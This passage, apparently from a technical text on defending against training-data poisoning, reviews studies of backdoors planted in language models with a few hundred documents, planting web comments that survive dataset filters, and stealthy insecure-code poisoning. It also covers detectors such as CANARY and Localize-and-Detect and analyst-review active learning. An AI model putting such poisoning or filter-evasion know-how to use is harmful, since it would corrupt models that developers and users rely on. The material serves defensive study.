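Guessing too high usually seems to do less harm than guessing too low. Removing up to 14% of the clean data from the CIFAR-10 classifiers' training sets had almost no effect on accuracy. In the digit experiment by Paudice and colleagues, a threshold that discarded about 10% of clean images raised the error from 3.7% to 4.4% when the training set contained no poison. But if most of the discarded files come from a few small publishers, the retrained classifier may start to block those publishers' programs.

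The company can often base its limit on where the files came from. Suppose 1,000 of a week's 25,250 benign files came from accounts it has no reason to trust, and it considers the other sources safe. Then the attacker planted at most 1,000 files, or 4% of the class. The company should compute scores using the whole class but remove files only from the untrusted accounts, so that it doesn't discard clean files from the other sources.

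The company could also remove files in steps. It would take out the highest-scoring 1% of a class, retrain, and check whether the new model's predictions for the removed files match their labels. If most don't match, the labels are probably false, and the company should remove another 1%. If nearly all match, the company can put that last group back and stop. This method needs several rounds of training and does not work for clean-label poison, whose labels are correct.

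If the company has some trusted files, it can set the threshold from their scores, as it does for incoming files, instead of estimating the amount of poison. For spectral signatures, it could mix 1,000 trusted benign files into the training set and remove only files that score higher than 99% of the trusted ones. The trusted files have to be included in training because a network may respond differently to files it was trained on. They also have to resemble the other clean files, or the threshold will be wrong.

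This threshold also limits the damage when clean points score higher than injected ones. In the worked example with injected points at (10, 0), trusted clean points would score 4 and injected points 64, so the company would remove only the injected points. With injected points at (1, 0), trusted points would score 1 and nothing would score higher, so the company would miss the injected points but remove no clean data.

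## Screening the training data of language models

The malware company also uses a language model to summarise suspicious files for its analysts, and attackers could reach that model's training data too. In pretraining, the model's developer trained it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents, mostly web pages. The company then fine-tuned it on about 5,000 instructions with example answers, some of which customers contributed.

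The training text of language models is harder to screen than labelled files. Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on labels, which web pages don't have, so screening can catch a planted page only if the page differs from the rest of the web. It may not, since a comment that praises one make of car over another could come from an attacker or a satisfied driver. There are also far too many documents for people to read.

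### How few documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker may need only a fixed number of documents, however large the dataset. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

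The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data of each. Every planted document had an ordinary opening, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model with the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed on every model size with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 on all of them, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

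The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's summary quotes the smaller percentage, which applies only to the largest model. The effect also varied more across model sizes than the headline suggests. With 250 documents, perplexity had risen by about 240 for the smallest model by the end of training and by 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the final increases were similar for all four sizes.

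When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have passed a filter. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly faded as training continued on clean text.

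In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) saw stronger fading. They planted claims that favoured one company over a rival, and these made up 0.1% of the training tokens. This raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean instructions. In their smallest model, fine-tuning reduced the increase from 18.6 points to 7.4.

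### What a fixed number means for a detector

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 planted ones, and a detector catches all 250 with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It also flags about 100,000 clean documents, so its precision is 250/100,250, or about 0.25%. At one minute per document, one person would need about 210 working days to check everything flagged. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.00025% for half the flagged documents to be planted ones.

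The developer can instead discard everything the detector flags, because losing 0.1% of the corpus probably does little harm. The detection rate then matters more than precision. If the filter removes 60% of the 250 planted documents, 100 remain, which was too few in the experiments. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant more. If the filter catches a share $d$, the attacker must plant $250/(1-d)$ documents to get 250 through, or 2,500 at a detection rate of 90% and 25,000 at 99%. Even an imperfect filter therefore makes the attack harder, particularly if planting thousands of documents leaves other traces.

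Methods that rely on poison making up a large share of the data do much worse. When 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, the guarantee Tran and colleagues proved for spectral signatures holds only if the poisoned documents lie about 1,550 standard deviations from the average of the clean ones.

### Checking where the text came from

The source of a document can partly replace the missing label. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in the comments section of a web page would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. In their own copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones, then ran the copies through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Each percentage below is a share of the pages that remained after the previous step.

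| Step | Pages that remain |
|---|---:|
| The page has a comments section | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead of 0.13%. At 0.13%, an attacker who chose pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 into the corpus. Most of those pages have no comments section, so the real effort would be smaller.

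The last three filters together removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but also 92.8% of the pages with ordinary comments, so they barely distinguish planted comments from genuine ones. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

Graf and colleagues suggest three checks that rely more directly on where the text came from. A developer could strip out comments or filter them separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from successive crawls to find new comments. They give no detection rates for these checks. Their estimate covers only one set of filters, and it may be too high because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not reveal.

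Text planted through advertising almost never enters training data taken from Common Crawl, because Common Crawl saves a page before its adverts load. A developer who collects pages with a full browser would lose this accidental protection.

For its own fine-tuning data, the malware company can record which customer contributed each example and limit how many it accepts from one account. With a limit of five, an attacker who needs 50 examples has to control ten accounts.

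### Quality and content filters

Quality filters work best against crudely poisoned data. A perplexity filter that scores short stretches of text would probably flag the gibberish in the 250-document study. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about companies. Filtering fine-tuning data by quality has the same weakness. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that it removed many openly harmful examples, but that malicious examples that looked harmless scored about the same as ordinary data.

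A content filter can instead look for a particular kind of harm. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) studied models that turn a task description into Python code. The attacker replaces safe code in the training data with code that does the same job but contains a security flaw. The attack uses no trigger and leaves the description unchanged. Improta scanned 1,200 training samples with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known unsafe patterns. The table includes the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is the detection rate.

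| Poisoned samples | Poison caught | Clean samples flagged | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 91 | – | – | – |
| 60 (5%) | 35 | 80 | 58% | 30% | 0.40 |
| 120 (10%) | 73 | 62 | 61% | 54% | 0.57 |
| 240 (20%) | 149 | 38 | 62% | 80% | 0.70 |

As the share of poisoned samples grows, F1 rises from 0.40 to 0.70, but the detection rate hardly changes. The larger share itself accounts for most of the improvement in precision. False alarms also fall, perhaps because the attack replaces safe code for security-related tasks, which Semgrep may be especially likely to flag by mistake.

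Semgrep still did better than the methods borrowed from image classifiers. Spectral signatures reached an F1 of at most 0.34 and activation clustering at most 0.40, both when 20% of the samples were poisoned. On one model, only 3% of the samples that spectral signatures flagged at that poisoning rate were poisoned, compared with the 20% expected from random selection. On data with no poison, one version of activation clustering flagged 61% of the samples. Improta used small models and a small dataset, so the exact figures may not apply to current code generators.

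### Anomaly detectors and language-model judges

A fine-tuning set is small enough for a developer to run a compute-intensive detector on every example. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mixed 100 injected examples with 5,040 benign ones from a set of mathematics questions. The injected examples were meant to make the fine-tuned model reveal questions that other people had contributed, but they read like ordinary exercises.

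The researchers ran three anomaly detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK) on the instructions alone, the answers alone and both together. They set each threshold to flag 2% of the examples, roughly the share that was poisoned. A real defender would not know that share. They also asked a language model to judge whether each example was relevant, responsive, safe and respectful of privacy. Five of the nine detector configurations caught no poisoned examples. The table shows the results for the other four configurations and the language model judge.

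| Detector | Text examined | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CVDD | Answers | 36.9% | 38.8% | 0.378 |
| CVDD | Instructions and answers | 13.6% | 14.3% | 0.139 |
| DATE | Instructions | 2.0% | 40.0% | 0.038 |
| SIK | Answers | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.020 |
| Language-model judge | Instructions and answers | 1.7% | 4.1% | 0.024 |

Picking examples at random would give a precision of about 2%, so only CVDD clearly beat chance. Even CVDD would have left about 60 injected examples in the data. In two of the model and dataset combinations that Furukawa and Oprea tested, injecting 50 examples at least tripled the share of other people's questions that they could extract almost word for word.

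The judge did no better than chance, probably because each example was harmless by itself. It might do much better on openly harmful examples, but a judge that reads one example at a time cannot detect the combined effect of many examples.

DATE's detection rate of 40% is based on very few injected instructions, because the researchers removed duplicates before running the detectors. DATE flagged 2% of the examples with a precision of 2%, which means about two correct alarms. A detection rate of 40% therefore implies that only about five distinct injected instructions were left. The attacker had apparently used the same few instructions many times. Counting repeated instructions before removing the duplicates might have been a better test than any of the detectors.

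### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning combines the effects of all the examples, so an auditor can examine the finished model for a fault that no single example reveals. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, compares the activations of a fine-tuned model with those of the base model from which it was made. CANARY uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. A feature may correspond to something recognisable, such as a formal style or a medical subject. The audit has five steps:

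1. Train the sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations.
2. Run 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts on the relevant subject through both models. For each prompt, record the activations for the last token at a middle layer and subtract the base model's from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Convert this difference into features and set those linked to style and formatting to zero.
4. Convert the remaining features back into activations and add up their squares.
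5. Average the result over the prompts and compare it with the average for a model fine-tuned on clean data. Raise an alarm if it is more than two standard deviations higher.

The score for a prompt $x$ is

$$S(x) = \bigl\|\text{Dec}\bigl(\text{mask}(\text{Enc}(h_{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_{\text{base}}(x)))\bigr)\bigr\|^2$$

where $h$ gives the activations, Enc and Dec are the two halves of the autoencoder, and the mask removes the style features. Suppose that clean fine-tuning shifts a style feature by 3 and a medical feature by 0.1, while contaminated fine-tuning shifts them by 3 and 1. If the two features are independent directions, the squared differences are 9.01 and 10 without the mask, which are hard to tell apart. With the mask they are 0.01 and 1.

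Parekh tested CANARY by mixing harmful medical advice into benign medical training data. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, CANARY had an AUROC of 1.000 even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. A method that looked for harmful output detected nothing when less than 7.5% of the examples were harmful. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens did not trigger CANARY.

In the abstract, Parekh claims this result for four model architectures, but the detailed results at 1% contamination cover only the one model. The tests on the other three used more contamination, and for one of them, SmolLM2, the AUROC was only about 0.82. The AUROC also fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 on the first model when Parekh fine-tuned it with a small version of LoRA, a popular method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. None of the models had more than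 about 2 billion parameters.

CANARY's score hardly depends on the amount of poison, which is another reason for caution. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination and 3.67 at 20%. If CANARY measured harmful training, 20 times as much contamination should probably have widened the gap more. The detector may be responding partly to some other difference between the two groups of models.

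CANARY works without examples of attacks but needs a trusted base model and a clean fine-tuned model for comparison. The malware company would have to fine-tune the clean model on examples it trusts.

### Searching for a poisoned task

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) audits a model using only its outputs. It looks for poisoning that makes the model insert the attacker's chosen content whenever the model performs a certain task, such as writing verse. The two-stage audit starts with a list of 141 candidate tasks, each with up to 30 prompts.

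The first stage looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The base model writes up to 64 tokens in response to each prompt. Both models then process the same prompt and response, and the auditor compares the probabilities they give to the next token at every position. If these are $p$ and $q$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

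where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. $D$ is 0 if the models agree and about 0.69 if they have no likely tokens in common. If one model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the other splits it 90 to 10, $D$ is about 0.10. The auditor averages $D$ over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

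Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so the second stage looks for repeated content. The auditor collects both models' responses to the three tasks and searches for strings of one to six words that appear in the fine-tuned model's responses but never in the base model's. Each string must contain a word that is new to the task, so that text copied from a prompt doesn't count. If such a string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses to a task, the auditor reports the task and the string. For one poisoned model, the string was "guatemala", which appeared in 87% of its verses.

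Sun and colleagues tested 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 benign examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method reported the correct task for 56 of them. Many of the attacks it missed had barely worked. Of the 53 models that produced the attacker's content in at least 60% of responses to the target task, it reported the correct task for 45. It flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model kept writing "make sure". The detection rate for successful attacks is high partly because the method raises an alarm at the same 60% threshold that defines success.

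All 108 models used LoRA. Parekh argues that a small LoRA add-on limits both the harm an attacker can do and the chance of detecting it, but these results suggest that at least some attacks are still effective with LoRA.

Both stages are necessary. When the researchers skipped the first stage and searched all 141 tasks for repeated strings, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and reported the correct task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. With so many tasks, some harmless phrase is likely to recur often enough in one of them to be flagged. But the shortlist of three can leave out the right task. When the benign training data covered 40 or 100 tasks, the method found the correct task for at most two of 12 poisoned models, compared with eight when the data covered 20. With a shortlist of ten, it again found the correct task for eight, but in the main experiment it flagged three of eight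 clean models with a list that long.

The method also depends on the auditor's list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, they classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. The method can miss content the base model already produces. One attack put the word "Birds" into 92% of a model's verses and escaped detection because the base model also wrote about birds.

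### From a flagged model to the planted examples

CANARY and Localize-and-Detect can't replace the checks on pretraining data. Both compare a fine-tuned model with its base, so a backdoor from pretraining is present in both models and may largely cancel out. Auditing a newly pretrained model this way would require a clean model for comparison, which its developer is unlikely to have.

CANARY reports that a model is contaminated, and Localize-and-Detect reports a task and a string, but neither method identifies the planted examples. The malware company can reject the model on that evidence, but if it fine-tunes again on the same data, the new model will probably have the same fault.

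Analysts can search the training data for a reported string, but the search may not find every poisoned example. Sun and colleagues detected one poisoned model because it kept using the word "shiny". That word appeared in three of the ten poisoned training examples and none of the 1,000 benign ones, so a search for it would have missed seven poisoned examples. To find those seven, analysts would have to examine the other three for another feature that all ten shared, such as the account that submitted them.

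## Choosing which cases an analyst sees and learning from the answers

The malware company's checks all end with an analyst, who opens a file or a training example and decides whether it is an attack. The investigation budget, $k$, is the number of cases that analysts can examine in a given time. With eight analysts who each settle ten files a day, $k = 80$. About 7,200 files arrive daily, so the company needs a rule for choosing which 80 the analysts examine.

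An attack that no analyst sees may do its damage, and it also never becomes a labelled example, so the next version of the detector learns nothing from it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), on language models that sort security alerts, warns that an alert closed at the first stage may get no further review. Active learning is training in which the algorithm chooses which samples a person labels next.

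### Five rules for spending the budget

Suppose the company gives every file both a distance score and a classifier's verdict. File A is more unusual than 99.9% of clean files, but the classifier gives it only a 4% chance of being malicious. File B looks ordinary and gets 97%. File C gets 51%. File D is one of 300 similar files that nobody has labelled.

Picking the most anomalous file selects A, and picking the one most likely to be malicious selects B. Uncertainty sampling selects C because its classification is uncertain. A diversity rule selects D, and a random draw could select any of the four.

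| Rule | What the answers teach | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Most anomalous | Which unusual files are harmless, and sometimes a new kind of attack | Attacks that look ordinary |
| Most likely malicious | Which of the classifier's confident alarms are false | Attacks unlike any that the classifier knows |
| Most uncertain | Where to draw the line between malicious and benign | Attacks that the classifier confidently calls benign |
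| Most diverse | What each region of the data contains | Rare attacks inside a large group of harmless files |
| Random | Roughly how much the other rules miss | Most attacks, because they are rare |

*SAGE* (2025), a paper on intrusion detection, lists two common variants of uncertainty sampling. One trains several models and picks the samples on which they disagree. The other gives priority to uncertain samples that resemble many others, so that one answer helps with many cases.

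The evidence for giving analysts a diverse set of cases to label is weak. In *Cyber Situation Awareness with Active Learning for Intrusion Detection*, McElwee and Cannady (2019) trained a classifier on about 40 labelled records from a public set of 700,001 network events. The classifier detected an average of 34.1% of attacks when they chose the records at random, 37.1% when they took one record from each of 40 clusters, and 32.5% when they used a version that varied the clustering. They also redrew any sample that contained no attack, which a real analyst could discover only by labelling the sample.

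Grouping the alarms by computer helped more. McElwee and Cannady repeated the labelling four times, using 160 labels in all, and added up each computer's alarms. This identified all the attacking computers, although there were only four.

### AI²: half the budget for each of two rankings

The best-known system of this kind, *AI²* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016), divides the budget between two rules. It looks for fraudulent users of a large online platform, such as people who log in with stolen passwords or open accounts with stolen credit cards. It describes each user with 24 daily measurements, including the number of successful logins and the time from login to checkout.

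Three outlier detectors score these measurements:

- The first uses principal component analysis to measure how far a user departs from the main directions of variation, much like the traffic detector on the Abilene network.
- The second uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder.
- The third estimates the joint probability density of all 24 measurements and treats a low density as suspicious.

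The scores have very different scales. The densities alone span more than 50 orders of magnitude, so AI² takes their negative logarithm first. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, to each detector's scores and replaces a score $S$ by

$$F(S) = 1 - e^{-(S/\lambda)^{\beta}}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the scale and shape of the curve. If $\lambda$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 1, a score of 6 becomes 0.95. This means that about 95% of users should score lower, not that the user has a 95% chance of being a fraudster.

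AI² averages the results of the three detectors, so a user needs high values from all of them to rank near the top. A user with values of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30 averages 0.76 and ranks below a user with three values of 0.80. Averaging lowers the rank of false alarms from a single detector, but also of attacks that only one detector can detect.

The system then goes through the same cycle every day:

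1. Score the day's users with the outlier detectors and with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, trained on all past answers.
2. Show the analyst the $k/2$ users with the highest outlier scores and the $k/2$ that the forest considers most likely to be attackers.
3. Add the analyst's $k$ answers to the labelled data.
4. Retrain the outlier detectors and the forest for the next day.

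The outlier half of the budget can find attacks that are unlike anything in the labelled data. Once the analyst has confirmed a few, the forest can find more like them, including some that aren't unusual enough to rank among the top outliers. The forest also learns which kinds of odd behaviour are harmless.

### The 12-week test

Veeramachaneni and colleagues tested AI² on three months of logs, which contained 3.6 billion lines and 318 known attacks that they could link to individual users. At $k = 100$, outlier detection alone found 42 of these attacks. The full loop found 143 when it started with no labels and 211 when it started with labels from the previous 28 days.

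The paper gives weekly detection rates for several budgets. These rates fit whole numbers of attacks that add up to 318, so we can recover the counts from them. The loop in the table started without labels.

| Cases a day, $k$ | Last week, outliers only (of 38) | Last week, full loop (of 38) | All 12 weeks, outliers only (of 318) | All 12 weeks, full loop (of 318) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 1 | 13 | 29 | 71 |
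| 100 | 2 | 24 | 42 | 143 |
| 200 | 3 | 33 | 71 | 190 |
| 500 | 11 | 34 | 142 | 242 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 36 | 227 | 273 |

The paper's headline result comes from the last week at $k = 200$, when the loop caught 86.8% of attacks and outlier detection caught 7.9%, an 11-fold difference. That was the loop's best week at this budget and one of the worst for outlier detection. Over all 12 weeks, the loop caught 2.7 times as many attacks as outlier detection. The overall ratio is lower partly because the loop started without labels. In the second and third weeks, the loop found 14 attacks and outlier detection found 16, because half the loop's budget went to a forest that had hardly learned anything.

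The advantage also shrinks as analysts can review more cases. At $k = 1,000$, the loop found 273 attacks and outlier detection found 227, so the loop is most useful where analysts are scarce.

Veeramachaneni and colleagues also claim a fivefold reduction in false positives. They get this figure by comparing the loop at $k = 200$ with outlier detection at $k = 1,000$, which still caught only 73.7% of the last week's attacks. At the same $k$, the two methods have almost the same false positive rate, because nearly all the cases either method picks are false alarms.

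Although the paper refers to deployment, the test was a simulation on past incidents. A record of which users had been reported stood in for the analyst and supplied answers immediately. Veeramachaneni and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks probably went unreported, and the simulation counts these as legitimate activity. A real analyst shown one of these users might have recognised the attack, but the simulation would have recorded a false alarm and trained the forest on the wrong label.

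Real analysts also take longer to answer. Scarce labels and delayed analyst feedback are central problems for teams that sort security alerts, according to a survey cited in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026).

### How many users did the test cover?

The false positive rate reveals how many users the system scored. At $k = 200$ in the last week, the analyst saw about five attacks and 195 clean users a day, and the paper puts the false positive rate at 4.4%. The number of clean users is therefore about

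$$\frac{195}{0.044} \approx 4,400$$

The rates for the other budgets give nearly the same number, and those for the third week give about 2,500. Yet the paper reports hundreds of thousands of daily active users on the platform. With 200,000 users, 195 false alarms would be a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

The paper's plot of the weekly share of attackers also fits the smaller number. The shares range from roughly 0.04% to 0.16%, and 38 attacks among 4,400 users a day for a week is 0.12%. So the test probably covered only some of the platform's users, or users who had already passed some filter, though the paper mentions neither.

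This makes the result less impressive as an example of finding rare attacks among many users. The analyst examined about 4.5% of the scored users every day. Picking 200 users a day at random would have caught one or two of the last week's 38 attacks, and outlier detection caught three. Over the 12 weeks at $k = 100$, random picks would have caught eight or nine attacks, compared with 42 for outlier detection and 143 for the loop. The loop learned something useful, but the test doesn't show that 200 cases a day would be enough for a platform with hundreds of thousands of users. Even in the loop's best week, about 42 of every 43 cases it showed the analyst were clean.

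### Reviewing the files most likely to be malware

A system built for malware puts its whole budget into a single rule. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, used 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. (Brad Miller, who led this work, is not the David Miller of the 2019 review cited earlier.) Each week their system labels the training files as follows:

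1. If enough antivirus products flag a file, label it malicious.
2. If they don't, but the current classifier gives the file a very high score, label it malicious too.
3. Send the highest-scoring files that remain to the reviewers, up to the budget.
4. Label everything else benign.

The last step explains why the system doesn't use uncertainty sampling. A file that nobody reviews is labeled "benign", so a review changes a label only if the reviewer finds malware. The same number of reviews therefore corrects more labels when more of the reviewed files are malicious. Reviews that confirm a file as benign still affect training, because the system gives those files ten times the usual weight.

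At a 0.5% false positive rate, the system detected 72% of malware without reviewers, 77% with ten reviews a day and 89% with 80. The first ten daily reviews added an average of 0.5 percentage points each, and the next 70 added about 0.17 each. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the detection rate was 17 percentage points higher than with uncertainty sampling, but that gain comes from the selection rule, the automatic relabelling and the extra weight combined.

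Of 6,873 malicious files that no antivirus product flagged at first, the system also detected 44% at a 1% false positive rate and 32% at a 0.1% rate.

These reviewers were also simulated. The system took each answer from antivirus results collected at least eight months after the file appeared. Making the reviewers miss 10% of malware and flag 5% of clean files as malware lowered the detection rate from 89% to 82%.

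Each week's classifier in the experiment trained only on labels that were available by then, except for those from reviewers. When Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues instead trained on the final labels for every file, detection without reviewers appeared to rise from 72% to 91%. Using final labels this way makes reviewers look nearly useless, because the classifier has already trained on the answers they would supply.

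Their budget of 80 reviews a day was generous by commercial standards. It covered about 7% of the files, which arrived at an average of about 1,200 a day. The paper cites an antivirus company that received over 300,000 files a day, of which 80 would be less than 0.03%. The researchers expect a larger training set to need more reviews for the full benefit, but they suggest training on only part of the data.

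### Mixing uncertainty with the search for new attacks

Uncertainty sampling alone keeps returning to the same boundary, while a search for new kinds of attack may spend the budget on oddities. Görnitz and colleagues, in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2014), combined the two for network traffic. Their detector draws a sphere around normal traffic and treats anything outside as suspicious. It asks about the connection $x$ with the lowest value of

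$$\delta\,\frac{|f(x)|}{c} + \frac{1-\delta}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j+1)$$

where $|f(x)|$ measures how far $x$ lies from the surface of the sphere, $c$ is a scaling constant and $\delta$ sets the balance between the two parts. The sum runs over the $m$ nearest neighbours of $x$, with $y_j = 1$ for a neighbour labelled normal, 0 for an unlabelled one and −1 for a known attack.

Suppose two connections lie equally close to the surface and each has ten neighbours. If all ten neighbours of the first are unlabelled, the average in the second part is 10/20, or 0.5. If the second has eight neighbours labelled normal and two unlabelled, the average is 18/20, or 0.9. The rule favours lower values, so it picks the first connection, which lies in an area nobody has examined. A connection surrounded by known attacks would score even lower, so the rule also favours connections near attacks already found.

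Görnitz and colleagues tested this on web traffic recorded over ten days at a German research institute, with 27 kinds of attack added. In each run they trained on 966 normal connections and 34 attacks, then tested on attacks of other kinds. Every version of the detector caught plain attacks equally well, but labels helped when the researchers disguised the attacks by adding ordinary web headers. Measured over false positive rates up to 1%, the detector without labels scored only 70% of the maximum on disguised attacks. With labels it separated them from normal traffic almost perfectly. It needed labels for only 3% of the training data (30 connections) if the rule chose them. For random selection, the paper gives both 15% (150 connections) and 25% (250).

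A later system, LOLAL, mixes similar rules without a formula to balance them. Ongun, Tian and colleagues built it at Microsoft to find attackers who use tools already installed on a computer (*Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning*, 2021). For example, Windows' program for managing certificates can also decode a disguised file into malware. The command is often the only evidence of such an attack, but administrators use the same tools legitimately.

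LOLAL sorts commands into one benign class and several malicious ones, and gives each command two scores:

$$U(x) = -\bigl(P_1(x)-P_2(x)\bigr), \qquad A(x) = -\log P(x \mid \text{class})$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. If they are 50% and 45%, $U$ is −0.05, and if they are 90% and 5%, it is −0.85, so a higher $U$ means the classifier is less certain. $A$ is high if the command is unusual for the class the classifier chose. LOLAL takes the most uncertain command from each class, then the most anomalous from each, and repeats this until it has enough commands. Selecting from every class keeps the analyst from spending all their time on the most common one.

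The researchers started with ten labelled commands and added five per round. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the classes, with five runs for each rule.

| Selection rule | 60 labels | 85 labels | 110 labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LOLAL (uncertain and anomalous) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Uncertain only | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Anomalous only | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Random | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
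| LOLAL with a linear classifier | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

Mixing the two rules helped most when there were few labels, and by 110 labels the rules were only a few points apart. Neither rule on its own clearly beat random selection. But 77% of the labelled commands were malicious, so it was easy to find attacks by random selection. If only one case in a thousand were an attack, 110 randomly selected cases would probably include none.

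The classifier mattered more than the selection rule. The same rule did far worse with a linear classifier in place of boosted decision trees. Stokes, who also worked on LOLAL, had earlier built a system called ALADIN with other colleagues. Ongun and colleagues describe it as combining an anomaly detector with a linear classifier to sort network traffic. The linear model may have suited that traffic even though it failed on command lines.

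LOLAL is also one of the few systems here that researchers tried with a real analyst. In each of three rounds, a security expert checked 50 commands chosen from 10,522. The expert confirmed 58% of LOLAL's malicious predictions in the first round, 63% in the second and 73% in the third. Among the uncertain commands, the share rose from 60% to 82%. Among the anomalous ones, it fell from 56% to 50%, then rose to 65%. The trend is encouraging, but each round used different commands and the trial covered only 150. The results don't show how many attacks LOLAL missed.

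### Changing the anomaly detector itself

AI² learns from answers by training a second model, while its outlier detectors go on flagging the same harmless oddities. Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, feed the answers into the anomaly detector instead. They start from an isolation forest, which splits the data at random thresholds until each sample is alone. An unusual sample takes few splits to isolate, so a short path means a high suspicion score. The score is

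$$s(x) = \sum_v w_v z_v(x)$$

where $z_v(x)$ is 1 if $x$ passes through node $v$ of a tree and 0 otherwise. In the original forest every weight $w_v$ is −1, so in a single tree a file isolated after four nodes scores −4 and one that takes 12 nodes scores −12.

The method shows the analyst the single highest-scoring file, then adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty:

$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; q - s(x)) & \text{if the analyst calls } x \text{ an attack} \\ \max(0,\; s(x) - q) & \text{if the analyst calls } x \text{ clean} \end{cases}$$

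Here $q$ is the score that separates the top 3% from the rest. Suppose $q$ is −6 and the analyst finds that a file scoring −4 is a harmless installer. The penalty is 2, and it disappears if each of the four weights on the file's path is lowered to −1.5. This also lowers the scores of other files that pass through the same nodes, so the analyst will see fewer installers of that kind. If the analyst confirms that a file is an attack, the scores of files that share its nodes rise.

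A further term keeps the weights close to their starting values, so a few answers don't overturn the whole ranking. Another term pushes confirmed attacks above the current cut-off and clean files below it. Das and colleagues keep this term very small, because a large one makes the method concentrate on regions where it has already found attacks.

In reported tests with a simulated analyst on eight public datasets, feedback often increased the number of anomalies found for a given number of cases reviewed. Feedback can't help with an attack that looks ordinary and shares few nodes with any confirmed attack, because the attack never reaches the top of the analyst's list.

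Similar methods differ in which cases they show the analyst next. *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021) describes OJRank, which puts similar anomalies together at the top of the list so that they take less effort to check. An analyst who has just examined one odd installer can quickly judge ten more like it, but the model learns less from the tenth than it would from a new kind of case.

### Measuring what the rules miss

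Every rule except random selection leaves some region of the data without labels, and a model trained on the analyst's answers can't show what is there. Analysts can check for missed attacks by reviewing a random sample of the cases that the other rules passed over. If $n$ of these reviews find no attacks, the share of attacks among the passed-over cases could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence.

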